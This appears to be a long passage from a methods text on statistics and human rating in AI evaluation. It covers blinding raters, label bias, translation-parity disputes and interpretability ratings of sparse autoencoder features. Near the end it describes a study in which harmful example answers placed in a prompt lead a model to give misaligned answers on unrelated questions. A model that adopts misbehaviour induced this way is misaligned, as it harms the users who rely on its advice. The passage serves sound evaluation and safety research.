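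The outputs that people score must be a random sample, because the judge's errors on the clearest or shortest outputs may differ from its errors on the rest. Researchers also need separate data for improving the judge. If they read the disagreements, adjust the judge's prompt and then use the same human scores for the correction, they will underestimate the judge's errors. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured a similar effect in a simulation with 200 labels. When the prediction model was fitted to the same labels used to correct it, 95% intervals contained the true value 87% of the time. Keeping the two uses separate raised this to 94%.

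If the judge matches people on all 30 outputs, the correction treats it as error-free, although a judge that errs on 10% of outputs would match people on all 30 about 4% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per system, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's scores towards those of the people who rated the human sample. If the same three people score every output in that sample, their preferences between the systems remain in the estimate. With the standard deviation of 0.2 points across raters used earlier, those preferences add a standard error of 0.12 points, however many outputs the judge scores.

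## Experiments on the rating procedure: blinding, order, context and choice of raters

The human ratings used to correct an LLM judge can also be biased. Bias pushes the result in the same direction in every run of the study, so unlike sampling error, it does not shrink as the sample grows.

Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but raters can see that B is new, and knowing this adds 0.2 points to its average score. A study with three raters might find a difference of −0.1 or 0.5. One with 3,000 raters would find almost exactly 0.2, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value of zero. Recruiting more raters averages out their personal leanings, but not the effect of knowing which system is new, because every rater knows it.

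The typical total error is √(bias² + standard error²). In the plain study, the standard error across three raters was 0.21, and a bias of 0.2 would raise the total error to 0.29. Even with unlimited raters and prompts, the total error would still be 0.2.

### What to hide from raters

Blinding removes this kind of bias by hiding information from raters. Raters are blind to system if they don't know which system wrote an answer. They are blind to condition if they don't know which experimental treatment an answer comes from, such as an ordinary prompt or one that threatens to shut the model down. They are blind to hypothesis if they don't know what the researchers expect to find.

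A study can succeed at only some of these. For example, raters may see unlabelled answers but read in the instructions that the study tests whether a new training method makes a model deceptive. They will then probably look harder for deception and count more doubtful cases as deceptive. The condition is often the hardest to hide, because the threat is part of the prompt and raters may need the prompt to judge the answer. Researchers can sometimes cut the threatening sentence from the prompt that raters see.

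### How raters recognise the source anyway

Removing a system's name does little to blind raters if its answers are easy to recognise. One model may write short bullet points and another long paragraphs with bold headings. After twenty pairs, a rater may notice that the answers come from the same two models, and an early preference for one of them can then affect every later score.

Early evidence suggested that most people could not recognise machine writing. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained crowdworkers to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Each read five passages. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3; chance accuracy was 50%. Briefly training another 1,170 people first raised accuracy to 55% at most.

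Later work found that some readers do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, used 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. In the first batch of 60, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of those five misclassified only one, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanised" to disguise them.

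Russell and colleagues found that one of their first five raters was excellent at detecting AI-generated text, and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Their result therefore shows that such readers exist but doesn't show how common they are. Even in this selected group of five, one rater caught only 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones. The models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

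*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) concludes the opposite, that readers cannot detect AI involvement unaided. Differences in design could explain this. The LinkedIn study used posts that a model had altered, whereas Russell and colleagues used whole articles written by a model, which give readers more evidence. Russell and colleagues had also selected their best readers. Detection in the LinkedIn study also depended on the model and the prompt. Researchers therefore can't know whether blinding works for their own raters and systems without checking.

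A wrong guess about who wrote a text can also bias ratings. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some readers suspected that comments labelled as human were written by AI because the writing seemed too polished, while others suspected that comments labelled as AI were written by a human because of typos and emotional language. If raters give lower scores to text they think is AI-written, polished answers will lose points whoever wrote them.

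Separate batches can also undo blinding. For *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), English teachers rated 200 stories by GPT-2 and then 200 by people. Nobody told them who had written the stories, but a sudden change in quality halfway through would have been a strong hint. The teachers may also have become stricter, more tired or more used to weak stories by the second batch. The researchers repeated the evaluation with three other teachers, who rated GPT-2 and human stories in a random mixture. Because the raters changed along with the order, comparing the two rounds cannot isolate the effect of order.

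Researchers who rate their own system's outputs, as some in Mei and colleagues' survey did, are the least blind raters because they know the hypothesis and often recognise patterns typical of their system.

### Random order, rewriting and guessing

If B's answer always appears second, a habit of favouring the second answer looks like a preference for B. Researchers can prevent this by randomly choosing which answer comes first, separately for each rater and prompt. The habit then favours each system about equally often, so it adds sampling error instead of bias. If it shifts ratings by 0.3 points, it adds a standard error of about 0.03 over 100 prompts for one rater. Putting each system first exactly half the time removes this error too. The order of the prompts should also vary between raters, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

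The order of the questions can also affect ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check answers for a list of errors and then give an overall score, while another group gave only the overall score. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that the checklist changed what people considered when they judged quality. Part of the increase could instead arise because the first group supplied both the error marks and the scores, so one person's dislike of an answer could affect both. Using separate groups for the error checks and the overall scores, as the researchers did for their main analysis, avoids both problems.

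Researchers can hide a recognisable style by rewriting all the texts in one format, as Si and colleagues did with a language model before experts reviewed the research ideas in their study. This suits a study of the ideas themselves but is poorly suited to a study of how helpful a chatbot's answers are, because layout and clarity are part of what helps a user. The rewriting may also correct one system's mistakes. A lighter version removes only names, stock openings and formatting marks.

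Researchers can check their blinding by asking raters afterwards to guess the source of each answer, but the guesses are hard to interpret because they may reflect which answers the raters liked. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 230 people each rated ten poems, five by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT, and guessed after each rating whether a human had written the poem. People tend to attribute work they like to a human. By the same reasoning, raters who expect the new system to be better will attribute the answers they like to it. If it is better, they will guess right more than half the time even though nothing in the text revealed the source.

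Before the main study, researchers can run a cleaner check of the blinding by asking a few people who will not rate quality to sort a sample of answers by system. If these people can do it, the raters probably can too. Researchers should look at each person's accuracy separately, because in a panel of three, one rater who recognises every answer supplies a third of the evidence.

### The claim of human parity in translation

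The best-known dispute over a rating procedure was mainly about who the raters were and how much of the text they could see. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. An insensitive rating procedure can miss a real difference, so the strength of the claim depended on the procedure. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored single sentences, out of context, on a scale from 0 to 100.

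Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether context would change how raters judged human and machine translations. They hired eight professional translators, who each saw a human and a machine version side by side, sometimes of one sentence and sometimes of a whole article, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Four judged adequacy, or how well the English conveyed the Chinese, and the other four saw only the English and judged its fluency.

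| | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share, without ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% | 0.24 |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% | below 0.05 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% | below 0.01 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% | below 0.001 |

The first row serves as a control. Läubli and colleagues replaced crowdworkers with professionals and used direct comparisons instead of scores, but they still found no significant difference in adequacy when raters saw single sentences. They found a significant difference only when raters saw whole articles.

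The reported p-values compare each row with an even split, but the claim about context depends on the difference between rows. If every judgement were independent, the rise from 46% to 58% would have a p-value of about 0.01 and the rise from 62% to 69% one of about 0.16. But the judgements were not independent, because a few people made all of them. The researchers also discarded four translators' sentence judgements because those translators had seen the same sentences within whole articles. The statistics alone are therefore weak evidence about other translators.

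The translation errors support this explanation. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three names for it, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but using all three in one article confuses the reader. The system could not keep names consistent because it translated each sentence separately.

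In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) showed all their raters the neighbouring sentences and examined two other parts of the procedure, one of which was the choice of texts. Half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On sentences first written in Chinese, raters ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's machine translation. On those first written in English, they ranked the machine translation slightly higher, but not significantly. In a reanalysis of Microsoft's own ratings, the human translation also led by about 5 points out of 100 on the sentences first written in Chinese (p = 0.06, or below 0.05 when the statistical model covered only those sentences). Adding raters would not have corrected this bias, because it came from the test sentences.

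To compare raters by expertise, two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the same translations. On a scale calculated from their rankings, the human translation scored 1.05 higher than Microsoft's among the professionals, which was significant, and 0.38 higher among the researchers, which was not. The professionals also agreed with one another more closely, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers.

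This comparison fits the idea that non-experts overlook subtle errors, but it involves only five people. Toral and colleagues had only two professionals, so the kappa of 0.25 may be particular to that pair. The groups also differed in native language as well as training, since one professional was a native English speaker and all three non-experts were native Chinese speakers.

Both re-tests concern a 2018 system, so they do not show how current systems compare with professionals. Missing context is still a problem in new evaluations. For example, raters who see single replies from a long conversation cannot notice that a chatbot contradicts what it wrote ten turns earlier.

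### Who rates, and what they overlook

Research on stories also found that expertise matters. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site with English teachers. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, the teachers could distinguish human stories from generated ones, but the crowdworkers could not. That paper also cites translation research that found extremely low agreement between linguists and crowdworkers. Some of the gap between experts and crowdworkers may reflect effort more than skill, since the crowdworkers in the story experiments "read" long texts in seconds, as Russell and colleagues recall. Russell and colleagues paid for written explanations, which makes skimming harder.

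Trained writers, however careful, are the wrong sample for a study of what ordinary readers prefer. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) uses both groups, with 28 expert writers and 131 members of the public comparing human and AI passages without being told which was which. The experts never judged their own work.

Tone can mislead even careful raters. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models answer cautiously or very confidently, or in simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers checked each of the 1,500 answers for various types of error, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the confident answers. They also found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

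Blinding raters to the system does not prevent this bias, because it comes from the text itself. A system that becomes more assertive after a change in training may appear more accurate even if its accuracy has not improved. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their own checks, which is that they expected confident wording to hide errors and so were biased judges of it. The models date from 2023, and newer ones make different errors, but the experiment is easy to repeat with any model that follows instructions about tone. For factual questions, researchers can reduce the problem by having raters check individual claims against a source instead of judging the answer as a whole.

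### What happens when raters see a label

Experiments that change only the label on a text give the most direct estimate of how much blinding matters. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and paired each with a GPT-4 version in the same style. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the text in each pair that better matched the style. One group saw no labels, one saw true labels and one saw swapped labels.

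People chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% when its label named Queneau as the author. Labels alone therefore moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, enough to change which writer's passage people chose more often. The confidence intervals treat one person's five choices as independent, but the effect would remain clear even if the standard error were twice as large. Some of the effect may be due to Queneau's fame. On the same task, the choices of thirteen language models shifted by 34.3 points, and by similar amounts when the labels named no author. Researchers should therefore hide the source from LLM judges too.

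*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) had 500 people rate written advice, and varied the advice's real source and its label independently. Advice from a language model scored 0.59 points higher than advice from people, whatever its label. Advice labelled as human scored 0.31 points higher than advice labelled as AI. If the two effects add up, a study that labelled all the advice correctly would have found the model ahead by only 0.28 points.

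The same pattern appears among trained evaluators. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) had 60 translation students edit and rate one human and one GPT-4 translation. Half the students saw true labels and the rest saw swapped labels. Total scores averaged 13.67 out of 15 under a human label and 12.35 under an AI label, an average gap of 0.44 points per five-point criterion. Students also made more corrections under the AI label. The study used only two translations, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for other texts.

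Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Disclosing AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average among 27,000 participants, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and none of the researchers' attempts to reduce the penalty worked reliably.

Other experiments found no significant effect. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each rated one of two very short AI-written stories. Average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 774 people rated texts with an AI label or no label, and trust was slightly lower with the label (p = 0.06). The table shows four of these results on a common scale.

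| Material | Preference for the text without the AI label, in standard deviations | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Literary style | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Advice | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.42 (99%) |
| Short stories | 0.14 | −0.17 to 0.45 |
| Informational texts (trust) | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.28 |

(The first figure is Cohen's h, a roughly comparable measure for percentages. The short-story figures follow from the published means and standard deviations.)

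The intervals overlap, so much of the apparent conflict comes from reading "not significant" as "no effect". Todasco and Cesare state that their study was too small to detect a small effect, and its interval easily includes the effect found for advice. They also excluded 43 people who could not remember the label, which suggests that some readers pay little attention to it.

Small samples don't explain every null result. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 people read an AI-written message about public policy. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, yet labels had no significant effect on how far the message changed people's views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy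 but had limited effects on other judgements. The wording of the labels may account for the difference, because those in the persuasion experiment named an expert AI model or a human policy expert and so presented both sources as competent. A change in policy views also measures a reader's judgement of a text less directly than a score for its style does.

Another possible explanation is that the effect of a label depends on whether raters expect a mixture of human and AI material. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing both human and AI profiles. Raters who compare two systems always see a mixture, so they may be especially sensitive to labels. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the effect also appeared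 in the advice experiment, where each person saw only one kind of label.

None of these experiments compares labels for two AI systems, such as an old and a new version of a model, so the effect of such labels could be larger or smaller. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation would be about 0.25 points, which is more than B's whole lead in the plain study, and hiding the names takes almost no effort.

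### What blinding cannot repair

Fully blinded raters may still judge by different criteria. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, people cited formality, spelling mistakes and clarity as signs of a human writer and also as signs of a machine. In a study of helpfulness, one rater may treat a refusal as a failure and another as good judgement. If system B refuses more often than system A, the result depends on how many raters of each kind the researchers happened to recruit. Recruiting more raters would make the average rating more precise, but it would not measure helpfulness under either definition.

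If all the raters misunderstand a criterion in the same way, their agreement will be high and the ratings alone won't reveal the problem. Hosking and colleagues exposed this kind of shared error by showing some answers beside the wrong prompt, which made the answers irrelevant but no less true. Raters correctly marked them down for relevance, but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request.

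Researchers can include test items in a pilot, such as a rude but correct answer and a courteous but false one. If raters call the rude answer inaccurate, the researchers need to rewrite the instructions or have different people judge accuracy and tone.

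## Alignment studies examined one by one

Alignment researchers use small panels of people to judge whether a pattern inside a model means anything, to check an LLM judge's verdicts on misbehaviour, or to decide a question after two experts have argued about it. A reader can ask the same questions about each study: who the raters were, what the researchers sampled, which raters saw which items, what the raters could not see, and which statistical test the researchers used.

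### Rating the features inside a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable idea, which single neurons often don't. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

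Nobody has a list of what the features mean, so people have to judge whether the features are interpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer model and included a blinded human rating, whose design later studies followed. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the SAE produced more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

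Blinding mattered because the paper argues that features are a better unit of analysis than neurons. Someone who reads twenty snippets of text hoping to find a theme will often find one, so a rater who knew which lists came from features could have favoured them without meaning to. Later studies compare one kind of SAE with another, where the differences are likely to be smaller and sample size is therefore more important.

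### Gated SAEs: 342 features, one rater each

The penalty normally used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps most features switched off, but it also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly the remaining features are active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that separates choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the choice. In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs to reconstruct the model's activity equally well. The researchers then used human raters to check whether the Gated SAE features were as interpretable as the standard ones.

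Five people rated features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated features from Gemma-7B. The paper calls them experts, and its acknowledgements thank a colleague for help with labelling. The SAEs came from three sites in each model: the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the MLP layers (the other main type of processing block), and the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. They covered five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma, for a total of 15 locations in Pythia and 12 in Gemma.

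For Pythia, each of five raters judged two randomly chosen features at each of 15 locations, one from a Gated SAE and one from a baseline SAE, for a total of 150 features. For Gemma, six raters also judged one feature from each type of SAE at each location, and a seventh judged two from each, for a total of 192. Raters looked mainly at the text that activated a feature most strongly. They wrote an explanation if they could find one, then answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether the feature was interpretable. The researchers scored these answers 2, 1 and 0.

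The raters saw the features in random order and did not know the type of SAE, the site or the layer. Because of a debugging problem, however, they rated the Gemma attention features separately and so knew which site those came from. This did little harm to the main comparison, because the separate batch contained both Gated and baseline features and the raters still didn't know which were which.

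A rater who knew the two designs might also have recognised which SAE a feature came from if the display showed how activation strengths were distributed. A Gated SAE has a threshold that removes weak activations, while a baseline SAE tends to have many weakly active features. The researchers could have tested for this by asking a few colleagues to sort features by SAE type.

The study paired each Gated feature with a baseline feature from the same model, layer and site, judged by the same rater, so that differences in rater strictness cancel out. It tested the 171 paired differences with a version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that allows for ties, and bootstrapped the confidence intervals.

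| Ratings | Pairs | Average lead of Gated SAEs | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | about 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | about 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

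(The averages for the two models are the midpoints of their intervals, and the pair counts follow from the design.)

The two models gave almost the same estimate. Their separate p-values are larger than the combined one only because each has about half the data.

### Is "at least comparable" justified?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that they could not definitively call Gated features more interpretable, but that the features were "at least comparable". The first conclusion follows from the test, which was one-sided; the usual two-sided p-value would be about 0.12. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the study had at least 80% power only if the true lead was roughly 0.2 or more on the scale from 0 to 2.

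The second half is one side of an equivalence claim, that Gated features are not worse by more than some margin. The lower end of the 90% interval is 0, so the data reject even a small disadvantage for Gated SAEs, and the conclusion holds for almost any margin a reader might choose. Full equivalence, which also limits how much better Gated features can be, would require a margin above 0.26, or 13% of the scale.

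That is a good result for a study of this size, but it is an average over three sites, and almost all of the lead came from the MLP outputs. For the residual stream, the interval reaches down to −0.28, so Gated features there could be worse by 14% of the scale. The claim that they are "at least comparable" is much less secure for the residual stream, which the two 2026 studies described below used for their SAEs.

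The finding for MLP outputs also deserves some caution. Multiplying its p-value by three, for the three sites, gives 0.009, which is still significant. But the appendix that reports it includes 18 other tests of sites, layers and raters, and a Bonferroni correction for all 19 would raise the p-value to about 0.06. Correcting for all 19 isn't strictly necessary, since many of the tests address other questions. A new set of ratings confined to MLP outputs would be a better check on the finding than any correction.

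The raters are a separate source of uncertainty. The bootstrap interval reflects the variation between pairs, but those pairs came from between seven and twelve people, depending on how many rated both models. Tests in the appendix suggest that some raters were stricter than others, an effect that pairing removes. On Pythia, raters may also have differed in how much they favoured Gated features (p = 0.05), and pairing does not correct for this.

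If ten raters shared the work equally and their leanings had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would rise from 0.079 to 0.092 and the lower end of the interval would move from 0 to −0.02. The conclusion would still hold, but by a small margin. With three raters, the same leanings would have contributed more error than all the variation between features.

Each feature had only one rater. This let the researchers sample 342 features instead of a few dozen, but it left them no way to measure agreement between raters.

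A claim about the Gated training method would also have to account for variation between training runs. The study covered 27 locations, and a second run at each might have produced a better or worse SAE. Features from the same SAE share the effects of its training run.

### JumpReLU SAEs: five raters and 405 labels

A few months later, the same group introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*). In Gemma 2 9B, they compared it with Gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest activations. They used nine locations and three levels of sparsity for each design, or 81 SAEs in total.

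Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, in random order and without knowing its design. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning it responded to a single idea. This produced 405 labels, or 135 for each design.

The paper does not specify whether the five raters saw the same feature from a given SAE or five different ones. If each rater's feature was drawn independently at random, the chance that any two raters shared a feature anywhere in the study is below 1%, because each SAE had about 131,000 features. If the researchers instead drew one feature per SAE and showed it to everyone, the study had only 81 features, and they could have measured agreement between raters, though they report no figure for it.

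The difference affects the error bars because the researchers calculated binomial intervals, which treat the 135 labels as independent. If half the labels for a design were "Yes", such an interval would extend about 8 percentage points either side of 50%. But if the labels came from 27 features with five raters each, and labels for the same feature had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3. The 135 labels would then provide only as much information as 45 independent labels, and the interval would extend about 15 points either side.

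Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the three designs were similarly interpretable because their ratings had similar distributions. The Gated SAE study offered stronger support for a similar claim. Comparing two designs requires an interval for the difference between their shares of "Yes" answers, not just an interval for each share. Even with independent labels, the interval for the difference would extend about 12 points either side, and the study would have 80% power only to detect a gap of about 17 points or more.

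Every rater judged all three designs at the same locations and sparsity levels, so the researchers could have improved the analysis by matching the labels, as they did before, and testing the differences against a margin. Matching would also have removed differences in strictness between raters, which the binomial intervals leave in.

In an automated comparison, also part of the study, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would activate. Across 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs. The human sample was far too small to confirm or contradict such a difference. The automated result could also reflect a small bias in Gemini Flash's explanations.

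### Using people to validate an LLM judge of features

Human ratings had a smaller role in two studies from 2026. In both, a language model scored the features and people checked the scores.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that explains what text activates a feature, what the feature then makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. An LLM judge scores the proposed connection from 1 to 5. To validate the scores, two authors rated the explanations of 40 features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's ratings. Because both rated all 40, this small study could measure agreement between raters, which the Gated SAE study could not do with its 342 features.

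The two authors' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87. When the researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a pass, the two authors agreed on 37 of the 40 features, and the judge agreed with one author on 38 and with the other on 37. The 95% interval for 37 out of 40 runs from 80% to 97%. Liu and colleagues chose features with low, middle and high scores, which makes them easier to rank and probably raised the correlations above what a random sample would give.

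Hiding the judge's scores prevented the raters from copying them, but the raters were still authors rating their own system's explanations. They may share assumptions about what a good explanation looks like, and two outside interpretability researchers might have been stricter.

The validation also doesn't cover the paper's largest gain over an earlier method, 66.7 against 27.8. That gain is on a different score, which measures how well an explanation predicts the feature's effect on the output. The researchers checked that score's LLM judge against a second language model. The two agreed on 87% of pass decisions, but two models can make the same mistake, as in the astronomy example in the section on agreement.

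Another result depends on sorting features by whether the text that activates a feature and the text it promotes have the same meaning, different but related meanings, or no clear connection. The paper reports that 70.7% of well-explained features fall into the second or third category. The two authors chose the same category for 28 of the 40 features (kappa 0.58), which is moderate agreement on the best-known verbal scale, though the paper calls it substantial. The 70.7% could change a great deal if most of the disagreements were about whether two meanings were the same, but would hardly change if most were between "related" and "no connection".

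Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, gave their raters a task with a correct answer. Three annotators recruited at a university read texts that activated a feature and summarised what the texts had in common. They then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Each did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. GPT-5-mini, the study's LLM judge, made the same predictions, and its answers matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time.

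An explanation is good if someone can use it to predict what the feature will do, and the predictions are checked against the SAE itself. Because this tests prediction rather than asking for an opinion about interpretability, a feature that merely looks meaningful will fail.

Each feature accounts for 15 of the 450 predictions, so the predictions are not independent. For a claim that the judge works on other features, the sample size is 30. The researchers also converted the predictions into an interpretability score for each feature. The model's scores correlated with those of the three annotators at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. If each correlation was calculated over the 30 features, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest runs from about 0.35 to 0.81.

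A match rate of 97% is compatible with a correlation of 0.63. When nearly all features are easy to predict, their scores bunch near the top, and a few differing answers are enough to change the order. The judge is therefore more reliable for showing that most features are interpretable than for ranking them.

Jin and colleagues used the judge to show that their training method does not reduce interpretability. The judge's scores averaged 0.924 for their method and 0.921 for the standard one. The human check included features from both methods, but 30 features were too few to show whether the judge favours one method by a hundredth of a point. The researchers did run the training five times with each method, so their analysis of the automated scores could include variation between training runs, which the 2024 rating studies lacked.

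### A blinded audit of misaligned answers

In the second line of work, people check a judge's verdicts on harmful behaviour. Emergent misalignment can also arise without training, from narrow bad examples in the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* whether this depends on how the examples appear.

The study placed eight harmful answers in the prompt, all giving either reckless financial advice or dangerous sports advice. One condition presented the answers as demonstrations of how the assistant responds, and the other presented them as documents to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The study used ten separate sets of eight answers, which gave 640 responses per condition for each type of advice.

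Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses. With financial advice, it found 30.6% misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%.

To allow for repetition across both questions and sets of examples, the researchers resampled the two together, which gave 95% intervals of 20 to 41 points for the financial gap and 22 to 42 for the sports gap. They also treated each of the ten sets as one observation and calculated how often random changes of sign would produce such a large average difference. All ten differences had the same sign for both types of advice, so p was 2/1,024, or 0.002, the smallest value possible with ten sets.

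Gupta and colleagues had criticised studies of emergent misalignment for relying on about 50 questions or fewer. Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, physical risk, health or law, which left 35. They then grouped near-duplicates into 16 families and gave each family equal weight. The gaps were still 28 and 27 points.

The human audit used a random sample of 80 responses from each of the four conditions, 320 in all. Two annotators independently labelled every response. They saw only the question, the answer and an anonymous number, not the type of advice, the condition or the judge's verdict. An answer that mentioned "the excerpts" could still have revealed its condition.

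The two annotators disagreed on six responses, which a third blinded rater decided. The annotators' kappa was 0.92, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.98. About 85% of the responses were harmless, so agreement on the misaligned ones alone is a stricter test. The published rates imply that this agreement was 93%, so the kappa does not depend on easy agreement on harmless responses.

| Condition | Misaligned according to people | Misaligned according to the judge |
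|---|---|---|
| Financial advice as demonstrations | 25 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Financial advice as documents | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sports advice as demonstrations | 21 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Sports advice as documents | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Human raters confirmed 40 of the judge's 43 positive verdicts, a precision of 93.0%, and found seven misaligned responses that the judge missed. Because the 80 responses were a random sample from each condition, a reader can use them to correct the full results, as in prediction-powered inference. The corrected gaps are about 34 points for financial advice and 30 for sports advice, compared with 30.0 and 31.6 from the judge alone.

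A very small panel is enough here because the difference between conditions is about 30 percentage points, and the raters had far less room for personal taste than those who judged whether a feature was interpretable. The result would be an artefact of these raters only if other people regarded nearly all the reckless answers as acceptable. The audit supports the claim only for Gemini with this kind of prompt, and the researchers found no such gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

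The paper makes a common error in the audit by giving a bootstrap interval of 0% to 0% for the condition with no misaligned responses among 80.

### What 14 confirmed positives out of 14 can show

Liu and colleagues ran further experiments on the same effect. In some, they placed the harmful answers in earlier assistant turns or in the output of a software tool, and asked the model to continue in the same style. In others, they tested a protective system prompt or supplied harmful documents through a search system. For these, one independent rater checked 80 more responses, again without knowing the conditions. The judge had marked 14 of the 80 as misaligned, and the rater confirmed all 14.

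Finding no wrong verdicts in a sample of 14 does not establish that the judge makes no false accusations in these conditions. If a share q of its positive verdicts are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 14 contains no wrong verdict is (1 − q)¹⁴. If q is 10%, the judge would still pass this check 23% of the time.

To find the largest share that the data leave plausible, a researcher sets the probability equal to 5% and solves for q:

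q = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) = 0.19

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of false positives is 19%. If the true share were higher, a perfect score on 14 verdicts would occur less than 5% of the time. The first audit's error share of 7% is well below this bound, and a judge with that error share would get all 14 verdicts right in 36% of samples.

The same formula, with the number of cases in place of 14, applies whenever people find no errors.

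| Cases checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the true error share |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. (A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper end, such as the figure of nearly 4% for 100 answers given earlier.)

The bound requires a random sample, but these 14 verdicts were a mixture. Seven were all of the judge's positive verdicts in one part of the search experiment. Checking all of them leaves no sampling error for that part, but they don't represent the other conditions. The remaining seven came from the experiments with earlier turns, tool outputs and the system prompt. Seven confirmed out of seven gives an upper bound of 35% on the error rate.

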